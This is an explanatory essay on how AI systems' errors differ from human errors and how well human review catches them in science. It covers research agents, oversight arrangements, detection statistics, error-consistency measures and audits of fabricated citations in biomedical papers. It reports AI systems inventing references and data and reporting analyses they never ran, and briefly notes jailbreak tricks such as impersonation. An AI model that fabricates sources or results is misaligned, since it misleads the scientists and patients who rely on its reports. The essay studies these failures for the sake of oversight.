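# Errors that AI systems make and people would not, and human review as a safeguard in science

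## AI in scientific decisions and the place of the human reviewer

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search the literature, analyse data, propose experiments and draft papers. These systems make mistakes, including some that a competent colleague would be unlikely to make. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a scientist reads and approves an output before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends on how many wrong outputs the scientist stops and how much sound work the scientist rejects.

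### Language models and research agents

Most of these systems rest on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A chatbot answers a question this way and then stops. This process doesn't check the answer against the world unless someone connects the model to a tool that can.

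*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines agents as language models with tools that run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a database query or a few lines of code. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires a research agent to carry out at least one stage of research and to select the next action within that stage itself. A scientist who asks a chatbot one question after another is therefore not using a research agent, because the scientist directs every step. A system that only proposes ideas can qualify, and so can one that goes from idea to finished manuscript.

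Agents are harder to review than chatbots. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a chatbot's user has one output to judge, while an agent's user faces many intermediate actions and results that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully read them. Gusev and Bernal Neira had this problem when they gave groups of agents a short statement of scope in several fields of optimization theory and physical science, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect would take them months to review in full. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but most of the uncertainty is about the unreviewed material. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of the respondents who save time with AI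 spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### The decisions these systems feed

One such decision is which hypothesis to test. SciMON, an early system that Ding and colleagues describe, retrieves findings related to a topic, generates a candidate idea, and revises the idea to make it less similar to those findings. A language model or a small panel of people then typically rates such ideas for novelty and plausibility. Nobody can check whether an idea is correct until the experiment has been run.

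Agents also work on literature reviews and meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so the choice of which studies to include can determine the answer before any statistical analysis is done. A reader can check that each cited study supports the sentence that cites it, but this check will not reveal relevant studies that the agent left out.

Later in the research process, an AI system may help choose which results are published. The AI Scientist, one of the first systems to produce whole papers, runs an automated reviewer on its own manuscripts and uses the reviews to select which results to keep. A person who reads only the selected papers does not see the discarded results.

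In medicine, AI outputs affect which treatment a patient receives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency clinicians then look at the images and decide, under time pressure, whether to intervene. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false finding can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

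### The case of the follow-up experiment

The discussion below uses one invented example. A small early trial has tested a new drug on patients. An AI research agent receives the trial data, excludes some records as unusable, chooses a statistical test, writes and runs the code, and searches for related trials. It then writes a two-page summary with references, concluding that the drug worked well enough to justify a larger follow-up experiment. A scientist who controls the budget reads the summary and decides whether to fund the follow-up.

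Much can go wrong before those two pages exist. The agent may have excluded patients who left the trial because of side effects, which would make the drug look better than it is. It may have swapped the labels of the treatment and placebo groups, or cited a paper that does not exist. The summary could read equally well in each case, and the scientist did not watch the agent work.

### Three arrangements for human involvement

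People often use "human in the loop" to describe any involvement of a person. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where an operator prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorizes consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people label data and give feedback that developers use for training. Here it means that an AI output takes effect only after a person has approved it, which is closest to the sense used for autonomous weapons. The person who checks the output is the reviewer.

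In the follow-up case, no money moves until the scientist signs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes both approval before every potentially consequential action and review after the agent has acted but before anyone commits to the result. The follow-up case is the second type. The agent did its analysis without interruption, and a single signature covers the excluded records, the statistical test and the references.

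In a second arrangement, which engineers call being "on the loop", the person supervises the agent and can intervene. The agent might be allowed to book laboratory time and order materials for the follow-up, while the scientist watches a log of its actions and can halt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, 2026) states that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Software can help by halting the agent when a risk signal appears, for instance when the agent is about to do something irreversible. The main change is that the experiment goes ahead if the scientist is busy, whereas it would wait if the scientist had to approve it.

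Lastly, a person may see only the final report, after the system has made and acted on all its choices. The agent would analyse the trial, run the follow-up and write the paper, and the scientist would read the paper. Something close to this already happens in computational research. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied FARS, a system that started on 12 February 2026, ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. They consider it increasingly impractical for people to inspect such output by hand. An automated reviewer had scored about three quarters of the 103 papers they analysed in the band labelled acceptable, so the scores would give a reader little help in deciding which to open first.

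The choice among these arrangements depends partly on how much people can review. The *Singapore Consensus* holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and it recommends placing human decisions according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It cites a Singapore government framework that asks for human approval at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundary that the user has set. A follow-up experiment on patients is a high-stakes decision, and no one can undo a patient's exposure to a drug, so even people who favour more autonomy for agents would probably want a person to approve it.

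Ding and colleagues write that almost every research system they reviewed keeps a human checkpoint, where a scientist might approve a hypothesis before laboratory work, sign off on code, or vet a draft. They examined 24 working systems in detail and found at least one point of human entry in 21 of them. That figure is a poor guide to how often a person approves an output before it takes effect, because their definition of an entry point includes choosing the topic or supplying a template at the start. Their full table lists approval at individual steps for only nine of the 24 systems. For another twelve, the only disclosed human role is providing starting inputs, and the remaining three list no human entry. People may still read the output, and the survey covers mostly computational research, where a bad result harms no patient.

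### Four outcomes of a review

The scientist's review of a summary can end in four ways, because the summary is either right or wrong and the scientist either accepts or rejects it. A summary is right if the trial data and the literature support its conclusion, even if the follow-up fails.

Suppose that the agent produces 100 such summaries from 100 trials, and that 20 are wrong. The numbers are invented for illustration.

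| | Scientist accepts | Scientist rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary is right (80) | 72: the follow-up has a sound basis | 8: a good lead is lost or delayed |
| Summary is wrong (20) | 8: money and patients go to an unfounded experiment | 12: review has stopped an error |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, which here is 8 out of 80, or 10%. With review, the scientist funds 80 follow-ups, and 8 of them, or 10%, rest on a wrong summary. Without review, the share would have been 20%.

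More generally, let e be the share of summaries that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Among the summaries that the scientist accepts, the share that is wrong equals

e(1 − D) / [e(1 − D) + (1 − e)(1 − F)].

If D equals F, this reduces to e. A scientist who rejects one summary in ten at random funds fewer experiments of every kind, including unfounded ones, but each funded experiment is as likely to be unfounded as before. Review lowers the error rate among approved outputs only to the extent that the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones. A high detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence that review works, because a scientist who rejects every summary also detects every error.

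*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's task as signal detection, a theory that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they report a problem. Sensitivity, d′ = z(D) − z(F), measures the first, where z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(D) + z(F)], measures the second, and a lower value means a greater readiness to reject. The scientist in the table has a d′ of about 1.5. A more suspicious colleague with the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero would catch about 78% of the wrong summaries, but would also reject about 22% of the right ones. Telling reviewers to be more careful may only lower their criterion, without making them better at recognizing a bad summary.

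Published figures need some care because researchers use the same terms for different cells of the table. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, a hit is the correct rejection of an error, so the study's hit rate matches the detection rate here. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is the acceptance of correct advice and a false alarm is the acceptance of wrong advice. Subtracting that false-alarm rate from one gives something like a detection rate, but only over cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the AI's, so it excludes cases in which both made the same mistake.

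The value of review also depends on what each outcome costs. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and they count the risks that human intervention itself introduces. In the invented example, review prevents 12 unfounded experiments and loses 8 good leads, so it pays if an unfounded experiment costs at least as much as a lost lead and the scientist's time is cheap. Now let the agent improve until only 2% of its summaries are wrong, and keep the reviewer the same. Out of 1,000 summaries the scientist stops 12 wrong ones and rejects 98 right ones. Review still pays if an unfounded experiment does more than about eight times the damage of a lost lead, which is plausible when patients are at risk and much less so when the follow-up is a cheap computer simulation. (A scientist who can send a doubtful summary back for a second analysis, instead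 of rejecting it outright, loses fewer good leads than this.)

All of these calculations assume a detection rate, but we can't learn that rate from the fact that approval is required. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions in a paper on automated decision-making that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. A reviewer may share the system's blind spots, or follow its recommendation against other available evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. The scientist with the two-page summary may also have no way to see which records the agent left out. It is therefore unclear whether the scientist's approval makes the decision to fund the follow-up safer, or by how much.

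## What makes an error unlike a human error

A scientist who checks the drug-trial summary has usually learned to review by checking colleagues' work. A colleague who fits a difficult statistical model correctly has probably also labelled the treatment and placebo groups correctly, so the scientist spends little time on the labels. This shortcut is reasonable with people, but it works with an AI agent only to the extent that the agent's mistakes resemble a colleague's.

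An error is non-human if its kind, place or accompanying signs differ from those of errors made by a person with similar ability at the task. The kind is what the wrong answer is, the place is the item or step where it occurs, and the signs are whatever comes with it, such as hesitation or other mistakes nearby. For example, swapping group labels is an ordinary kind of error that a tired student might also make. But its place is unusual if the report's harder statistics are all correct, and the usual signs are missing if nothing else in the report looks hurried.

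Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man named Roger labels photographs of cubes almost perfectly, but once calls a cube a hippopotamus. In his error rate, this mistake counts the same as calling the cube a box. Rathkopf and Heinrichs then imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. The error rates alone favour the AI, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that these rates leave out what the errors are like. We can leave this out when judging a human expert, because we make the same sorts of mistakes ourselves and know roughly what to expect.

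The argument shows that a single error rate is too little information, but it is less convincing against numbers in general. A list of separate rates for each kind of error, with the harm each kind does, would cover Roger's case. However, someone would have to know the kinds of error in advance, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect strange errors to cause harm that nobody could have anticipated.

### Four readings of "a human would not make it"

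On the strictest reading, an error is unlike a human error only if no competent person ever makes it. One competent person making it is a counterexample, and these are easy to find. People have ridiculed language models for their answers when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published by an AI company, also reports the answers of 10,000 people, of whom only 71.5% chose driving.

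The people still did better than 48 of the 53 models, which supports the weaker claim that people make the error, but less often than most models. GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten attempts, about the same as the human figure, but the human figure comes from many people who answered once each, while GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. The comparison also covers only one question, and some of the 10,000 people may have clicked without thinking.

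On a third reading, an error is unlike a human error when it is odd for someone with that much skill to make it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for a web application to practise three chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions. In one, Black was already in check on White's turn to move, which cannot happen in chess. A novice programmer might fail to make the pieces draggable, but would at least check that the application could be used to practise the endgames. Mineault and colleagues expect that developers may soon fix this particular fault.

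Lastly, a person might make the same error as an AI system, but with less confidence. Rathkopf and Heinrichs cite a well-known photograph of a panda that researchers altered too slightly for people to notice. An image-recognition network labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99% probability. People also misidentify animals, but usually in poor photographs, and they tend to say they are unsure.

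The definition used here is closest to the readings about skill and confidence. Frequency can make an error non-human only when overall ability is the same. An agent that makes all of a colleague's mistakes twice as often is simply less able than the colleague. But if the two have equal error rates and the agent swaps labels more often, it must make fewer mistakes elsewhere, so its errors fall in different places.

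### Clustering, ignorance and consistency

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that human mistakes follow recognizable patterns. They come at the edge of a person's knowledge and cluster there, so one calculus mistake suggests others. The same person is also likely to answer some calculus questions with "I don't know". People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Many safeguards rely on these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because dealers who do one task for too long make mistakes.

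Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors lack these marks. The errors do not cluster by topic, and a model states an obvious falsehood as confidently as a truth. Models are also inconsistent, so one that can explain what makes a product profitable may later make errors about what money is. For the scientist with the trial summary, an error in the references would therefore not suggest which other part to check, and a correct paragraph about dosage would be weak evidence that the next paragraph is correct.

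This essay gives no measurements, and its claim about clustering is probably too strong. Errors that look random to a person can still be concentrated in places that the person has no reason to suspect. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* gives a small, fully controlled example. Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks to predict the next step of a game whose correct probabilities he could calculate exactly. To predict well, a network had to classify the current board and keep track of whether a hidden switch was on or off. Average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences the predictions were about as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. The boards it misclassified were mostly close to the boundary between two classes. Whether the same happens in large language models is unknown, but a system's failures can follow a pattern that its average score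 does not reveal.

Schneier and Sanders also list ways models err like people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, as it does with respondents in an opinion poll. Models tend to fall back on familiar place names, and some remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules would also work on a person, such as pretending to be someone else, but others would not, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of typed characters.

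### Passing an exam without understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make Schneier and Sanders's point about inconsistency more exact in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start by asking why exams work on people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, yet we conclude from a good result that the student understands the rest. They argue that this works because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question about the middle line exposes the mistake. Examiners choose questions that nobody with a common misunderstanding can answer correctly.

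Formally, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a smallest set S of texts such that any f in H that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. An exam made of keystone questions is therefore a valid test for people.

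The keystone is a valid test for language models if every interpretation a model can have is also in H, the set of interpretations people can have. If a model can misinterpret the concept in a way that no person does, it may agree with the correct interpretation, f*, on the whole keystone and still differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and they call each text the model then gets wrong a potemkin.

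The trial agent could correctly define an intention-to-treat analysis in its summary, saying that every patient counts in their assigned group whether or not they finish the treatment, and then write code that drops everyone who stopped taking the drug. A scientist who reads the correct definition would normally assume that the analysis follows it, because a colleague who can explain the rule can usually apply it.

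Mancoridis and colleagues first tested for the gap between explaining a concept and applying it. They asked seven models current around the start of 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit existing ones.

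| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is double the error rate because guessing would get half of these questions right, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The rates also varied among models. On generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 0.23 and Qwen2-VL's was 0.62.

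Two further tests compare a model with itself. In the first, the model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate query whether the text is an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases (an average incoherence score of 0.22, again doubled). In the second, a model that has answered a standard exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. The answers and grades disagreed in about 31% of cases (an average rate of 0.62, also doubled). Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because the test does not count cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer, which also show a misunderstanding.

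These two tests may not measure the same weakness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest incoherence scores, at 0.64 and 0.61, but their rates on the self-grading test were among the lowest. The small reasoning model o3-mini showed the reverse, with 0.03 for incoherence and 0.66 for self-grading. These models are old, and their rates are little evidence about the systems that scientists use in late 2026.

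A more basic problem is that the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. In response to the concern that the tasks may be too hard, they give examples of failures that they judge a person who understood the concept would not make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and found that it improved the models' later performance only modestly. This makes it less likely that one definition was too easy a test, but it does not provide a human error rate. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier work by Lupyan showing that some people who can state the rule for even numbers still mistake 798 for an odd number. Under the strict definition, a single mistake like this counts as potemkin understanding in a person.

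### Measuring whether errors fall in the same places

To find out whether people and models make errors on the same items, researchers must test both on one set of items. The share of items that both get right or both get wrong is high whenever both are accurate, so it does not by itself show whether their errors overlap. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two judges who are each 95% accurate agree in this sense on at least 90% of items, even if they have no error in common.

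Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to people and image-recognition networks in 2020, in a paper that happens to share the title *Beyond Accuracy* with the study of AI overseers mentioned earlier. If two judges have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, they agree by chance on a share of items equal to

c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With observed agreement c_obs, kappa is

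κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose that two judges are each 80% accurate. They are both right by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. If they in fact agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. If they agree on 72%, it is 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125. For 100 items, the counts are these:

| Observed agreement | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Kappa |
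| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68% | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| 72% | 66 | 28 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 84% | 72 | 16 | 12 | 0.5 |

If one judge is the AI and the other is a scientist who works through each item without seeing the AI's answer, the scientist is wrong on 12 of the 20 items the AI gets wrong when kappa is 0.5, and on 6 of the 20 when kappa is 0.125. A lower kappa therefore means that this kind of review catches more of the AI's errors, as long as the scientist really does the work again.

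*LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition under unusual distortions, found kappas between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. People don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, the average kappa among ten human observers was 0.489, and single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but some pairs of people evidently differ from each other about as much as people and models did in *LAION-C*. A claim that a model's errors are unlike human errors therefore depends on which people the model is compared with.

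Kappa also becomes hard to interpret when one judge is much better than the other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. For example, a model might be 95% accurate and a person 70% accurate, with the person failing on every item the model gets wrong. The two would still agree on only 75% of items, against 68% expected by chance, and kappa would be about 0.22. As AI systems overtake people on a task, kappa will tend to fall even if people also fail on every item the systems still get wrong. Kappa is zero when only one judge makes errors and undefined when neither does.

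*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that kappa also does not take account of which wrong answer a judge gave. If Roger and a careful colleague fail on the same photograph, they count as agreeing, even if one said "hippopotamus" and the other said "box". Kappa measures whether errors fall on the same items, but not their kind or their signs.

### Why average accuracy misleads a user

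The chess application is a case of jaggedness, meaning uneven ability, so that success on hard tasks does not predict success on tasks that look easier. The economist Joshua Gans has built a mathematical model of what this does to users. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line and scatters points on it at random, where the AI has the correct answer. Between two neighbouring points a and b, it has to interpolate, that is, estimate an answer from the two it has. He assumes that the correct answers wander randomly along the line. The expected squared error at a task x is then

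(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a),

which is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle. Longer gaps are therefore worse, and the user cannot see where they are.

Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is larger when the points fall at random. The gap around a randomly chosen task is then, on average, twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is also twice what one would calculate from a gap of average length.

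A benchmark average that gives every gap equal weight will understate the error that users meet, though one that sampled tasks as users do would not. Even with the corrected average, the scientist cannot tell whether this particular trial falls in a long gap. In the model, a user who tolerates spans of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross at all if they cannot see the pillars. If they could see the pillars, they could cross the short spans and avoid the long ones.

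A better AI is still uneven. If the number of pillars doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the user's path is still on the longer ones. The errors do get smaller, and for many purposes that is what counts. Gans offers no data, and his result depends on progress filling in all regions equally.

Mineault and colleagues report something similar in measurements of long software tasks. They divide the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time. This ratio would be about 0.3 if every minute of work carried the same risk of failure. For leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, it has stayed near 0.2, while the length completed half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is about 0.04, which means that their risk of failure falls much more steeply as the work goes on. They attribute this to people's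 ability to notice that something is going wrong and change course. That explanation is plausible but untested, and it fits the chess case, where the agent had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions.

### Some hard cases

Researchers have measured fabricated references in AI-written text, but people fabricate references too, as fraud. The fabricated reference can look identical in both cases, so the difference has to lie in where it appears and what signs accompany it. A dishonest author usually invents a source because no real one supports the claim, whereas an AI system may invent one for a statement that any textbook would support. A reviewer who looks for a motive would therefore check the surprising claims and skip the uncontroversial ones.

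After certain brain injuries, some patients confabulate, filling gaps in memory with false accounts that they believe. A language model's confident inventions resemble confabulation more than fraud, because neither involves an intention to deceive. So this kind of error does occur in some people, but it is foreign to those who normally analyse drug trials. Rathkopf and Heinrichs remark that we would suspect a psychiatric disorder in someone who made Roger's mistakes, and Schneier and Sanders note that we tend not to give such people decisions to make. The definition therefore compares the system with a person of similar ability at the task.

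Visual illusions are the reverse case, in which people make an error that the machine doesn't. Two lines of equal length look unequal to almost everyone if arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, but a program that counts pixels measures them correctly. Such errors fall outside the definition. They still lower kappa, because any disagreement does, and they could cause a false alarm in review if a scientist rejected a correct measurement because the lines looked different.

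### Evidence that models and people err alike

Much of the case so far rests on intuitions about what people would do, but people do worse than those intuitions suggest. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday events to complete. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove. People often got such items wrong, and their overall accuracy was 71%. They were better at judging directions relative to Chicago than relative to a painting, although the geometry is the same.

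The models tended to do worse on the questions that people also found difficult. The model that matched people best was gemma-4-12b, whose accuracy across categories of question had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The correlation was more moderate for individual questions. Inattention does not fully explain the human errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of 70 people retry questions they had missed, the participants tended to repeat their mistakes and even justified them. This counts against the assumption behind the potemkin tests, that people who grasp a rule apply it reliably.

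But gemma-4-12b was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 reached 90% and 87%, well above the human participants, and their answers resembled the human ones less. This may partly reflect the ceiling effect that also limits kappa, because a model that makes few errors has little room to share people's difficulties. Whatever the cause, it makes little practical difference to a scientist, because the stronger models, whose answers resemble people's least, are the ones likely to be analysing trials.

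*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined the kinds of errors that people and AI models make on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle. Software then ran the altered program and kept it only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. This procedure reproduced about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the errors made by two open-weight models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort.

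The recovered programs show what rule the solver may have followed. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent human error fits a program that picks the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. People and models both tended to follow rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. For both, the most common fault was basing a correct operation on the wrong feature, as in this puzzle.

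LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random model error as more model-like than a random human error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The scores were 0.65 to 0.69 with all the models pooled. They were 0.57 to 0.63 for the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people did, which is not reliably better than guessing.

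This is strong evidence that better models can make the same kinds of errors as people, but it has limits. The classifiers used rough counts of program operations, and a finer description might separate the errors better. About half of the errors fitted no recovered program, and these may include the strangest ones. The comparison also covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model configuration had failed at least once, which excludes any puzzle that only models get wrong. Across all 400 puzzles, the ones that were hard for people differed considerably from the ones that were hard for models. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, and the models' results were more similar to each other.

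Better models look less human in Studdiford and Lupyan's study, which compares which questions are hard for people and for models. They look more human in the study by LeGris and colleagues, whose classifiers compare what goes wrong on a puzzle that both have failed. These results fit together if stronger models make mistakes that look like a person's but make them on different problems. Neither study involved scientific work. If the pattern carries over, the trial agent's rule for excluding records might be one that a colleague could have written, correct for most patients but wrong for those who left because of side effects. It might also appear in an analysis where the scientist had no particular reason to check it.

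## Errors of this kind in scientific work

The agent in the drug trial could make several kinds of error that researchers have already studied in working systems. It could cite a paper that does not exist, fill gaps in the data with invented measurements, report an analysis it never ran, misread a figure, or reach a different conclusion if the scientist asked again. These errors have different causes and give the scientist different amounts of warning.

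### Invented references

A language model writes references like any other text, one token at a time. Suppose the agent has written that earlier trials support the drug and now needs a source. A likely continuation is a surname common in the field, then a title naming the drug and the disease, a journal that publishes such trials, and a recent year. Each part fits the ones before it, but nothing in the process requires the whole reference to match a real paper. If thousands of training documents cite the same paper, the most likely continuation is usually the true reference. For an obscure trial, many combinations of names, titles and journals would fit, because the model hasn't learned one specific reference to reproduce.

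*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another cause in later training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. This training tends to reward confident, well-formed answers and penalize "I don't know", so a model may supply a reference where it should leave a gap.

Whether a prompt asks for sources also matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, found no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for them. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University's nursing school, says that fake citations usually get into papers when an author writes a statement of fact and then asks an AI tool for a citation. A tool that Topaz himself was using to polish a paper inserted a fake reference,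 which got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) then audited 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*. For each reference with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, their software compared the title in the reference list with the title on record. A language model screened out mismatches in which an author had merely misquoted the title. The software then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

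One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated the detection software's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was a false alarm. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the software missed.

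The audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most invented references. An invented paper has no identifier, so the audit could detect one only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by searching for titles, whether or not the reference had an identifier. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues used. Some titles had always been untraceable because of formatting faults or obscure sources, so they used the untraceable share from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess.

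By August 2025 this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. At roughly 51 references per paper, the PubMed Central figure comes to about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times the rate in the *Lancet* audit.

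The larger estimate can't identify which references were invented, and it would include anything else that made titles harder to trace after 2022. However, arXiv papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI also had more untraceable references, so AI is the most likely main cause.

Both teams found fake references spread across many papers, with few in each. Nine in ten of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged contained only one or two. Papers with many fake references are easier to recognize, such as a 2025 surgical paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake, described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

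People often make mistakes in references, but the papers they cite usually exist. CIDRAP cites reviews in which about a quarter of references in medical journals contained an error. A reader who has the wrong year or page can still find the paper with some effort, which is impossible if the paper was never written. The closer human counterpart to invented references is the paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues could not tell how many of their cases came from paper mills rather than from careless use of AI.

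A fabricated reference is correctly formatted and on exactly the right topic. Zhao and colleagues found faint statistical signs of fabrication. The named authors were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher, and those who did match had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable genuine references. A famous name is therefore no sign that a reference is genuine. Searching for the title is a much better test, but it is getting less reliable because Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for papers that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

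Peer reviewers seldom run such a search. Zhao and colleagues found the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Corrections after publication are also rare. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

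### Invented structure in data

An AI system can also invent measurements. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, explains how this differs from an ordinary wrong prediction. (Omics is the part of biology that measures thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once.)

Training a model is like drawing a smooth curve through a cloud of points. There are far more points than the curve can follow, so it captures the trend and misses the details. The model makes predictions by reading values off the curve, and the safest answer is the average one.

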